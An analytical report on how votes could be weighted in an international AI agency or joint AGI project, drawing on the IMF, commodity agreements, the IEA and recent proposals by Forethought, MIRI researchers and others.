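# Weighting votes in an international AI agency by compute, chip production or AI investment

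## What weighted voting is and what an AI agency would decide

Under weighted voting, some members of a body have more votes than others. Shareholders vote this way in companies, as do governments in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where a larger financial stake brings more votes. Most other international organisations give every state an equal vote. In recent years researchers have proposed an international agency to set and enforce limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its founders could give each state one vote, or they could give states votes in proportion to their AI capacity, which might be measured by computing hardware, share of world chip production, or investment in AI.

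That choice would revive a recurring dispute over voting rules, which O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe in *Reconciling Power and Equality*. Rich states claim more power because they pay more, and poor states answer that sovereign states are equal. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the major voting systems and find all of them controversial and unsatisfactory in some way.

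### Weights, thresholds and vetoes

A member's voting weight is the number of votes it casts, and its vote share is that number as a percentage of all votes. The yardstick is the quantity a body uses to calculate these weights. The World Bank's main lending arm uses shares of its capital. Commodity agreements, which regulate the market in a product such as coffee or tin, use exports and imports.

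The majority threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. A high threshold makes it harder to impose a decision on an unwilling member, but it also makes every decision slower and more difficult to reach. A veto is the ability of one member to stop a proposal alone. Sometimes the rules grant it outright, as they do to the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A member can also have a veto because it holds enough votes to keep the others from reaching the threshold. The IMF requires 85% of votes to amend its charter or to change the quotas that determine voting weights, so any member with more than 15% can block such a change. Only the United States has that large a share, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note.

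Two devices soften the effect of a yardstick. One is basic votes, which every member receives equally before the yardstick shares out the rest. They make up about 5% of the total in the IMF, and the Asian Development Bank's agreement set them at 20%. In a body of 100 states, a 5% pool gives each state 0.05% of the votes and a 20% pool gives each 0.2%. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) points out that a fixed percentage, unlike a fixed number of votes, keeps its value as members subscribe more capital. The other device, giving a group of members a share of the votes to divide equally, can go much further. When the International Fund for Agricultural Development was founded in 1976, developing countries outside the oil exporters' group OPEC pledged less than 1% of its money and received a third of the votes this way.

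A cap is an upper limit on any one member's share of the vote. Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, eventually capped the United States at 40% of the vote, however much it used the system.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose three members, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can pass one together. C therefore has as much power to pass proposals as A or B, despite holding only 2 votes.

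The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each member's voting power. For each member, it counts the possible groups of yes voters that reach the threshold but would fall short without that member. The member's index is this count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

| Members voting yes | Votes | Result | Members whose departure defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
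| A | 49 | Fails | – |
| B | 49 | Fails | – |
| C | 2 | Fails | – |
| A and B | 98 | Passes | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | Passes | A, C |
| B and C | 51 | Passes | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | None |

In the bottom row, any one member can leave and the other two still have enough votes, so nobody gets a mark. A, B and C have two marks each, so each member's index is 2/6, or one third, although their vote shares are 49%, 49% and 2%.

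If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together fall short with 51 votes, as do B and C. The only groups that can pass a proposal are A with B, and all three together. A and B are decisive in both groups and C is decisive in neither, so the index becomes one half for A, one half for B and zero for C. A and B now each have a veto, while C's 2 votes cannot change any outcome.

By the same count, a cap may achieve little. Suppose a body has one member capped at 40 votes, sixty members with 1 vote each, and a threshold of 51. The large member needs eleven of the sixty small members to win, while the small members need fifty-one of their sixty to win without it. With 40% of the votes, the large member has a Banzhaf index above 99.99%, calculated over all possible groups.

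That figure rests on the strong assumption that every group is equally likely, as if each state tossed a coin. Real states tend to vote with their allies and against their rivals. If the sixty small members always vote together, their 60 votes pass whatever they like and the large member has no power. The index therefore describes what a set of rules makes possible before anyone knows who sides with whom, and it is poor at predicting a particular vote.

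Many international bodies rarely count votes. Payton (2010) reports in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that in the IMF and the World Bank the chairman establishes the sense of the meeting instead. She argues that states still bargain with the likely vote in mind. A government that knows it would lose has little reason to hold out, so the weights shape the consensus. Their influence is limited, though, in a way that matters for AI. Zamora quotes a 1954 argument that outvoting a state achieves little when the organisation depends on that state to carry out the decision.

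### Compute and frontier AI

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, using thousands of chips at once. The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of the H100's. The H100 is made by the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

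The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ of them and its GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives these figures and defines frontier AI as general models that are the largest yet in training compute and that may pose significant risks to national security. A vote weighted by compute would depend on a country's stock of chips, but the rules that members vote on would often concern the operations used in a single training run. A country with many chips may use most of them to run existing models, in which case its stock would be a poor measure of how much a limit on training would affect it.

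### An AI agency and a joint AI project

Proposals for international control of AI describe two different kinds of body. Here "AI agency" means one that sets rules, inspects for compliance or enforces the rules, and "joint AI project" means one that builds advanced AI with its members' money. Belfield keeps the two separate. His International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop safeguards, monitor whether states comply with them and eventually inspect data centres. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier models.

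Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe what a strict agency would do in the most detail. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and it provides for export controls and sanctions against states that refuse. Its governing council can revise the thresholds, which is a large power because the upper limit is below the training compute of several models already in use when the draft appeared.

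A joint project faces the questions of a company board. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ties votes to equity, reserves a two-thirds majority for decisions such as the goals given to the system, its deployment and the release of model weights. (Model weights are the internal numbers of a trained model and have nothing to do with voting weights.)

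| Subject | AI agency | Joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The size at which a run needs approval, and the size at which it becomes illegal | Which runs to fund, how large, and which company carries them out |
| Chips and data centres | Which sites to monitor and inspect | How many chips to buy and where to put them |
| Money | The cost of inspectors, and who bears it | Capital for training, and each member's return |
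| Sanctions | Penalties for breaches, including loss of access to chips | Loss of benefits for states that train rival models |
| Release of models | Safeguards that national regulators apply | Whether to deploy a model or publish its weights |

A way of weighting votes that looks sensible for the joint project may be a bad one for the agency. In the project, the voters are mostly deciding how to spend their own money. The agency's decisions most affect the states with the most chips, since those states have the most to disclose and the most to stop doing. Weighting the agency's votes by compute would therefore give control of the inspections to the states with the most to inspect. Those states might not join otherwise, but the agency might then inspect very little.

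### Obstruction, stake and payment

The argument for weighting votes by compute is that a state with many chips can defeat a limit on AI by staying outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. An agency without the states that hold the most compute, above all the United States, would have little to govern, and extra votes are one way to persuade them to join.

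A veto, like weighted votes, can help keep powerful states in an agency. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, report that Australia, the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, wanted unanimity instead of majority voting, and that the others agreed in order to keep Australia in. Scher and colleagues propose something similar. Their council starts with two members, the United States and China, and with equal votes either can block any decision. If some states could obstruct the agency, that is at least as good an argument for giving them a veto as for weighting votes, and a veto doesn't require measuring how many chips each state has.

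Chip production also gives a state the means to obstruct, since Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. But the more natural argument for weighting votes by chip production is that producers have a stake in the outcome. Exporters and importers of coffee vote by their trade in coffee because the agreement affects their income, and a state whose factories make AI chips would lose sales under a limit on chips. Commercial interests are only one kind of stake, however. If advanced AI could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, people in countries without chip factories have as much to lose as anyone, and the argument leads to votes by population. Zamora cites a version of this reasoning, that states with more people should have more votes because human beings are equal. He adds that it cannot explain why a rich state should outvote an equally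 populous poor one. In his account, the reason for that was practical, as states came to accept that international organisations would not work otherwise.

Weighting votes by money has the simplest justification, which is that those who pay should decide. Donors can also enforce this by withholding support. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to create a Capital Development Fund under their own control, and Zamora writes that it failed partly because rich countries did not support it. The objection is that paying is a much heavier burden for some countries than for others. Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate in *The Global Democratic Deficit* that 1% of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to the size of their economies, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries hold around 70% of the votes. Druschke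 and Nievas point out that citizens of a democracy pay taxes according to their means and still vote as equals.

"AI investment" can mean either a state's payments into the agency or what companies spend on AI within the state's borders. Only the payments support a claim to have bought votes. Private spending is another measure of capacity, and a state could have a great deal of it while contributing nothing to the agency's budget.

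### How common weighted voting is

The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, set up in 1804, appears to have been the first international organisation to weight votes, which it did when choosing its chief inspector. Commodity bodies took up the practice after the First World War, and the IMF and World Bank followed in 1944. Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought, about 45% of these used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

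That fifth is probably a slight overestimate. The category covers all rules that give some members more power than others, not only those that give them more votes, and the organisations with missing records are disproportionately non-economic ones with no major power among their founders. New weighted bodies have become rarer since the late 1970s.

Weighted voting is concentrated in financial and commodity organisations. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and regulating a commodity raises it by 30. Having a major power among the founders raises it by only 8. An organisation with none of these features has a 2% to 7% probability of weighted voting. They argue that banks need depositors and commodity agreements need the big traders, so these members can set conditions for joining. Dealing with international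 security raises the probability of a unanimity rule by 48 points but has no significant effect on weighting.

A joint AI project that raises capital from governments resembles a fund, so weighted votes would be normal there. An agency that inspects data centres and punishes violations is more like a security body. The evidence on voting in such bodies is mixed. An older study of 80 governmental organisations, cited by Zamora, found weighted voting and high thresholds most often where the issues were vital to the members, though it mixed national bodies with international ones. But the IAEA, the model that Belfield and others have in mind, does not weight votes. It reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology, and each governor has one vote.

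## Proposals to tie votes in an international AI body to money or capacity

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme that gives states votes according to the compute they own or the chips they make. The fullest proposal for weighted votes in an international AI body, from the research group Forethought, ties them to money. It concerns a joint AI project rather than an agency, though the project would have some of an agency's powers. Other proposals give vetoes to a few states or leave the voting rule open.

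### Equity and votes in a joint AI project

Forethought published its scheme in January 2026 as a work-in-progress note with a short draft treaty. Governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the author defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author modelled the project on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

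Nine countries would found the proposed body. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Founders would invest and vote in proportion to their equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
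|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train frontier models without the project's permission and doesn't attack the members. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among these countries, and the other half is split by population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them 0.026%, and a country with a sixth of their combined population would get another 0.83%. Even that country would have no seat on the board of governors unless it also bought shares, because seats go only to countries that provide more than 1% of the investment.

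Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions would be 100% and every other member's would be zero. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the author's summary of the scheme, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They include the model's goals and release, the choice of company to build it, amendments to the treaty, enforcement, and rulings on which countries are in good standing.

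The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over two thirds. If every share carried a vote, they could pass a major decision against all the other shareholders, but would probably fall short if even one founder defected. China, which the author wants to join, could in principle buy the whole 23%, which would give it more votes than the eight smaller founders combined. It still couldn't block the nine if they voted together, even with the support of every country that holds reserved equity.

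The proposal's main argument for an American majority is feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that it controls outright. A majority would let the United States decide ordinary business quickly, while the two-thirds rule would restrain it on the most important decisions. In exchange, it would get other countries' money and talent, and a secure supply of chips. The 23% would be sold in stages to pay for successive training runs, the largest of which could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend in compute continues.

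This differs somewhat from the principle that those who pay should decide, because the author starts from a vote share that the United States might accept and sets its payment to match. No other state can win a majority by paying more, since only 23% is for sale. If the reserved equity is free and all other shares cost the same, the United States would provide about 58% of the money for its 52% of the equity.

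In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, the author has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all, because AI may not accelerate its own development as sharply as the author once expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make it safe. The author also concedes that the scheme underrepresents most of the world's population, but says it may be the best available if the United States would not accept less influence.

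That defence depends on a guess about what the United States would accept. A 34% share would already let it block any major decision. The other 18 percentage points give it control of ordinary decisions, and the note offers no evidence that the United States would refuse to join without that control.

### Shares that carry no vote

The American vote share could be well above 52%. Companies and individuals can buy equity but cannot vote, so every share they buy reduces the total number of votes. If *x*% of the equity carries no vote, the United States has 52/(100 − *x*) of the votes. This reaches two thirds when *x* is 22, since 52/78 = 2/3. Companies alone could give the United States a two-thirds majority by buying nearly all the shares on sale.

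The United States might have that two-thirds majority from the start. Shares that nobody has bought presumably carry no votes, so before the first sale the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%. The reserved 10% may not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. If the reserved equity has no vote, companies would need to hold only 12% of the equity for the United States to have two thirds of the votes.

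| Equity unsold or held by companies and individuals | US vote share if the reserved 10% votes | US vote share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 12% | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In every case where the United States has two thirds of the votes, only the founders' condition prevents it from making a major decision alone. That condition requires two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. The summary includes this condition, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. The author presents the treaty as a more detailed statement of the same proposal, so the omission is probably an oversight.

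Without the condition, a United States with two thirds of the votes could choose the company that builds AGI and decide when to deploy it. It could drop the author's suggested safeguard against an AI loyal to one country. It could also amend the treaty, including the voting rules, and declare another country no longer in good standing, which would cut that country out of AI-related trade.

The obvious fix is to write the founders' condition into the treaty. That condition gives New Zealand the same say as the United States, so the main check on American power in this weighted scheme would be a vote in which all founders count equally. The treaty could instead require two thirds of all equity, counting non-voting equity in the total. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points from other countries. But major decisions might become almost impossible. If companies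 held the full 23% and the reserved equity had no vote, only the founders' 67% could vote, and any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a decision.

Forethought also proposes checks that don't depend on voting. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If one founder could use a switch alone, it would have a veto over the project, however little equity it held. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

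The author suspects that the United States wouldn't accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the project's chips and can destroy only those. A founder's power to disrupt the project would then be proportional to its share of the compute. This is the closest the scheme comes to weighting by compute, although it weights the power to halt work, not the power to decide. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the encryption.

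### An investor that also regulates

The project's members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. Non-member countries that trained such models without permission would lose AI-related trade. States that had bought votes by investing in the project would therefore also decide which models of this size others could train.

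The argument that those who pay should decide is much weaker here, because permitting a rival's training run doesn't use the shareholders' money, and they would profit from refusing. The safeguards for major decisions also may not apply. The draft lists enforcement as a major decision, but not approvals for outside training or changes to the 10²⁷ limit, which it leaves to the project. Unless a new limit counts as a treaty amendment, the United States could decide both with its simple majority. An American company that wanted to train a large model outside the project would need only its own government's votes.

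### A council of two

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has no voting formula. The United States and China can each block its council and veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and runs inspections. The council's members pay for the regular budget on a scale they set themselves, and paying more brings no extra votes.

The two governments would control individual training runs as well as general policy. In any member country, a run large enough to require approval would need it in writing from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. China could therefore stop a training run in France, and the United States could stop one in China.

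Consensus makes it hard to change the rules, and this treaty might need frequent changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They propose research restrictions to slow that trend. If it continued, the training limits would have to fall too, and either government could block that by withholding consent.

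As a partial remedy, the draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This helps in an emergency that both governments recognise, but does little if one of them would rather keep the old limit.

Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote. The council could invite some of them to take part in its debates, or admit more states as full members. Scher and colleagues expect candidates to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", but leave the choice to negotiation. They want to keep the council small because each new member would get a veto. A state with a minor role in the chip supply chain would therefore have either the same veto as the United States or no vote, whereas weighted voting could give it something in between.

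*Article III*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows the council to vote. Members seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. On a council of three or more, the others could outvote the United States or China. That would make it easier to enlarge the council without causing deadlock, but the two powers would have less reason to accept its authority. Forethought's survey of international organisations associates unanimity with high compliance and a low risk of exploitation. For a treaty that depends on two rivals to obey it, compliance is probably worth the delay caused by requiring unanimity.

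### Partnerships that leave the voting rule open

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would pool their resources to build frontier models. The proposal is for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with substantial talent, data and computing infrastructure but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

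They propose no voting rule and leave the institutional choices to the founders. They want fast decisions and warn that long searches for consensus have slowed some earlier multinational projects. Appointed managers would run the partnership with considerable freedom, and member states would oversee them.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or talent, and that those contributing more could get greater access to the models and more licensing rights. A country that supplied many chips would get more use of the models, but not necessarily more say over how to build or deploy them. Forethought's proposal, by contrast, gives shareholders both profits and votes. Separating the two could make unequal contributions easier to accept, since a small contributor would have less access but keep its say in decisions. A large contributor,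 though, might want control over the dangerous decisions more than it wants better access to the models.

Belfield is more sceptical that any voting rule would survive. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and weighted votes like the IMF's for a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that all three risk either gridlock or a majority against the United States. He expects that the American government would make the decisions and notify or consult the others, who would have no formal right to decide.

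A contribution formula can keep the United States from being outvoted, as the 52% share shows. With that share, the American government would make ordinary decisions and the others could only object, which is also the result Belfield predicts. The two proposals differ on major decisions, where the founders' condition, if in force, would let the smaller founders in Forethought's proposal legally block the United States, while the allies in Belfield's could only complain or leave.

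The allies' threat to leave would have some force, since a project without them would lose money, talent and parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield imagines them building a rival project without the United States, but he calls this very much a second-best option for them and notes that the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. The threat would also weaken once the allies had paid for data centres, which Belfield proposes building in the United States.

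His precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, whose foreign partners belong to three tiers that reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives, whether it can bid for subcontracts and how early it gets access to the aircraft. Here too, partners that pay more get more benefits, while the United States keeps the lead.

Belfield sets out no voting rule for his International AI Agency or for the Secure Chips Agreement that would support it. Under the agreement, countries that produce advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any country that didn't comply with the agency's safeguards. The missing rule matters because a country found non-compliant could lose its supply of new chips, and Belfield doesn't specify who would vote on that finding or how large a majority it would need.

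### A seat for chip producers

When these proposals use compute, they mostly use it to decide who has duties. *Enhancing Global AI Governance*, from the European think tank CFG, describes an international registry to which owners of large computing clusters in member states would report the clusters' location and capacity. The registry's stated purpose is to track who owns and uses compute, though it could also supply the data for weighted votes.

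A place in the chip supply chain can earn a country a seat. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement needs the active participation of only a few countries, because the companies at the crucial steps are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Forethought's proposal makes four supply-chain countries founders because they have "hard power" over AI development. They could refuse to sell the United States chips or the machines that make them, or threaten to supply China. They would get little of the equity, but four of the nine founders are enough to block a major decision if the founders' condition applies.

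A seat is a much cruder reward than votes in proportion to output, but it spares the drafters from comparing a Dutch lithography machine with a Korean memory chip and lets them leave Taiwan out. Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as the producer of most of the world's AI chips, so a formula based on chip output could give it more votes than any other member. They would have Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear safeguards, without becoming a party. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to improve the chances that China will join.

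Taiwan could still invest in Forethought's project under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization. In a footnote, the author suggests that it might get equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip factories. Since votes are based on equity, Taiwan would then get some of its votes in exchange for chip production. Under the draft treaty, every member could make a similar exchange, because members can contribute goods and services as well as money. The treaty doesn't set a value for these contributions, so the members would have to agree on how much equity a chip factory is worth.

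## Votes by trade and oil consumption: commodity agreements and the International Energy Agency

Commodity organisations avoid haggling over each member's number of votes by writing a formula based on trade statistics into the treaty. The International Coffee Organization, set up under a 1962 agreement, recalculates its members' votes this way every year.

### The coffee formula

The organisation still works under the *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019). Exporting and importing countries form two chambers, each of which can block a decision. Each chamber has 1,000 votes, regardless of how many members it has or how much they trade. Every member gets five basic votes, and the members of each chamber divide the rest in proportion to their average volume of coffee exports or imports over the previous four calendar years. In a chamber of *n* members,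 a country with a share *s* of the chamber's trade gets 5 + *s*(1,000 − 5*n*) votes, rounded to a whole number.

In March 2026 the exporters' chamber had 28 voting members. Their basic votes came to 140, which left 860 to divide by trade. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) gives these figures for a large exporter and a small one:

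| | Brazil | Burundi |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly exports, 2021–2024 (60-kg bags) | 42,657,806 | 169,758 |
| Share of the chamber's exports | 41.07% | 0.16% |
| Basic votes | 5 | 5 |
| Votes for trade | 353 | 1 |
| Total votes | 358 | 6 |

Brazil exports 251 times as much coffee as Burundi but has only 60 times as many votes. Without basic votes, Brazil would have 411 votes and Burundi 2. Gabon exports no coffee but still has five votes. The chamber's total never changes, so five votes are always 0.5% of it.

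The four-year average matters most for countries with erratic harvests or sales. Vietnam exported 16.9 million bags of coffee in 2022 and 7.8 million in 2023, according to the International Coffee Organization. A formula based on a single year would have cut its trade votes by about half, but the average credits it with 11.1 million bags. In an AI agency, the same averaging would delay the gain in votes for a country whose AI capacity was growing quickly.

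Members of the International Coffee Organization that don't pay their fees lose their votes, and the others divide them. The organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) lists Brazil with 325 votes when all 42 exporters are counted. Fourteen of those countries had persistent arrears, and suspending their votes raised Brazil's total to 358 with no change in its exports. The fourteen account for only 1.3% of exports but had 79 votes between them, mostly basic ones. Liberia, which exports 163 bags a year, owed £78,840. Basic votes therefore protect small members only if those members can afford their fees.

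### A cap that leaves a veto

The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs 70% of the votes cast in each chamber. Brazil can block any proposal alone because the other exporters have only 642 votes. The eighteen smallest exporters make up nearly two thirds of the chamber's members but have 139 votes, far short of the 301 needed to block one.

Among the importers, the European Union votes as a single member and accounts for 82% of the trade. The formula alone would give it about 795 votes, but the treaty bars any member from holding two thirds of its chamber's votes. The EU therefore has 666, and the other importers share the rest. Japan gains the most, with 99 votes instead of about 59.

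This cap stops the EU from winning a vote in the importers' chamber alone, which it could do with 795 votes. With 666 it needs 34 more, and Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and Switzerland each have enough to supply them. Norway and Tunisia have 15 and 12, which aren't enough even together, so neither can change the result when all seven importers vote. Within the chamber, the EU's Banzhaf index is 79%, that of each of the four middle-sized importers is 5%, and that of Norway and Tunisia is zero.

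The cap doesn't change what the EU can block. The other six importers have 334 votes, less than half of what a proposal needs. They also can't hold a valid meeting without the EU, because the quorum is two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Only a cap of 300 votes or fewer would end the EU's veto, and that would give a member with 82% of the trade at most 30% of the votes.

An AI agency could easily end up in the same position. If the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, as Abecassis and colleagues estimate, capping its share of votes at two-thirds and requiring 70% to pass a measure would stop it from passing measures alone but would let it block any of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agency does when no measure passes. If every new limit on training needs a vote, a veto could leave the agency with nothing to enforce, which is a more serious problem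 than a blocked coffee project.

### Changing the yardstick for coffee

In 2022 the members adopted a new formula in the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), which would base half of the trade votes on the volume of coffee and half on its value. A country that sells expensive beans would gain votes from one that sells the same weight of cheap ones. The chambers, basic votes, cap and 70% threshold would not change.

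The new agreement also separates votes from fees. Members currently pay in proportion to their votes, so the cap on the EU's votes also limits its fees. The EU has a third of all the votes in the two chambers and owes about a third of the budget. Under the new agreement, fees would depend on a country's combined imports and exports, with no cap. The EU's imports alone make up about 45% of the trade volume used to set the current votes, so its share of the budget would probably rise while its votes stayed below two thirds of the total in the importers' chamber.

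The EU had not signed by 24 March 2026, according to the International Coffee Organization (2026), which gives no indication that the fees are the reason. Votes count towards bringing the new agreement into force, and the countries that had completed the process held 28.3% of the exporters' votes and 16.7% of the importers'. The members have extended the 2007 agreement to February 2028 to allow more time. Even a modest change to the measure can therefore take years, because the members with the most votes under the old formula have the most influence over its replacement.

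An older commodity treaty allocated votes by promised trade instead of past trade. In a 1949 text held by the National Library of New Zealand, importers and exporters again have 1,000 votes per group, but each group divides its votes according to the purchases or sales its members guaranteed for the current crop year. A country gained votes by committing to buy or sell more. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give a state votes for the chips it had placed under inspection and none for the chips it had not.

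### Votes for standing forest

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 also has two chambers of 1,000 votes, for producers and consumers of tropical timber. The consumers' formula resembles the one for coffee, with ten basic votes each and the rest by imports. The producers' formula counts trees that nobody has cut down:

| Producers' votes | How the producers divide them |
|---|---|
| 400 | Equally among Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, then equally among each region's producers |
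| 300 | By share of the producers' tropical forest |
| 300 | By the average value of net timber exports over three years |

An Asian country with 30% of the producers' forest and no timber exports, in a region with ten producers, would get about 13 votes from the regional share and 90 for its forest, or 103 in all. If votes depended only on exports, it would have none. A government that restricts logging therefore loses some votes but keeps most of those it gets for its forest, which suits an organisation that deals with conservation as well as trade.

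African producers pool the votes that the formula gives them and divide them equally. More forest in Gabon raises Africa's total, but Gabon gains no more than any other African member. In the treaty's other two regions, each member keeps its own votes from the formula. This difference looks more like the result of negotiation than of principle.

For an AI agency, the timber agreement's mixed formula is at least as useful a model as the coffee agreement's. It counts exports, which measure a state's commercial interest in selling, and forest, which measures the resources a state holds, whether or not it sells them. Votes for the chips a state owns would work like the votes for forest, since a state that left its chips idle or stopped training large models would keep its votes. But a state can buy more chips far more easily than it can add rainforest, so votes for compute might encourage the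 build-up that the agency wanted to slow.

The timber agreement also prevents a few big traders from passing its most important decisions alone, however many votes they have. These decisions need two thirds of the producers' votes and 60% of the consumers', and at least half of the members voting in each group must be in favour.

### Oil weights and the International Energy Agency

In November 1974, a year after Arab producers cut off oil to several Western countries, sixteen industrial states founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to share oil in an emergency. Its members were all oil consumers, so they didn't need separate voting chambers for exporters and importers. Each member's votes were the sum of a basic number, equal for all members, and a number based on its oil consumption.

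Every member of the International Energy Agency has three general voting weights. The founders also distributed 100 oil-consumption weights according to how much oil each country used. A member's combined weight is the sum of its general and oil weights. The United States had 3 general weights and 48 for oil, giving it 51 of the 148 combined weights, or 34%. Japan had a combined weight of 18 and West Germany 11. Luxembourg had only its 3 general weights because it used too little oil to earn more. When Finland joined later, it got 3 general weights and 1 for oil, according to the Tractatenblad (2022), the Dutch treaty gazette.

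| Decision, under the 1974 rules | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 60% of combined weights and 50% of general weights |
| Not activating emergency measures when the whole group was short of oil | 60% of combined weights and 36 of the 48 general weights (12 countries) |
| Not activating them when one country was short | 42 of the 48 general weights (14 countries) |
| Emergency measures that the agreement did not provide for | Unanimity |

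The United States could not pass anything alone. If all members voted, an ordinary decision needed the support of at least eight countries, whatever their oil consumption. The United States also could not block an ordinary decision alone, because the other fifteen members had 66% of the combined weights, but it could do so with the help of either Japan or West Germany. If a single member ran short of oil, the United States had the same say as Luxembourg over whether the others should share their supplies, because oil consumption did not count in that vote.

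Ratification showed how much the oil weights mattered. The agreement was to enter into force once six states with 60% of the combined weights had consented. According to the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977), nine states had consented by 18 December 1975, including West Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, but together they held less than 60% of the weights. The United States consented on 9 January 1976, and the agreement took effect ten days later.

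The American share of the weights has fallen since then, as each new member has brought three general weights with it. The IEA had 32 members when ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd, so the general weights now come to 96. If the oil weights still added up to 100 and the United States had kept its original 51, it would have 26% of the combined total, and it and Japan, with 18, could no longer block a decision together.

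An AI agency could copy this design with compute in place of oil, but the voting power of a country with most of the compute would depend heavily on how many states joined. A country with 75% of the world's compute would have 78 of 148 weights in a body of sixteen members, more than enough to veto a decision that requires 60% of the weights. In a body of 190 members it would have 78 of 670, or 12%, because the general weights would far outnumber the compute weights.

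### Emergency measures that start without a vote

The IEA's founders designed its emergency measures to take effect unless members voted to stop them. If the group lost at least 7% of its oil supply, each member had to cut its consumption by 7%, and the members had to share the available oil. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rose to 10%. The IEA's staff, in consultation with oil companies, would determine whether the loss had occurred or was about to. A committee of members then had 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report, after which the Governing Board had 48 hours to meet. Unless a special majority decided otherwise within a further 48 hours, the measures went ahead, and members had fifteen days to carry them out.

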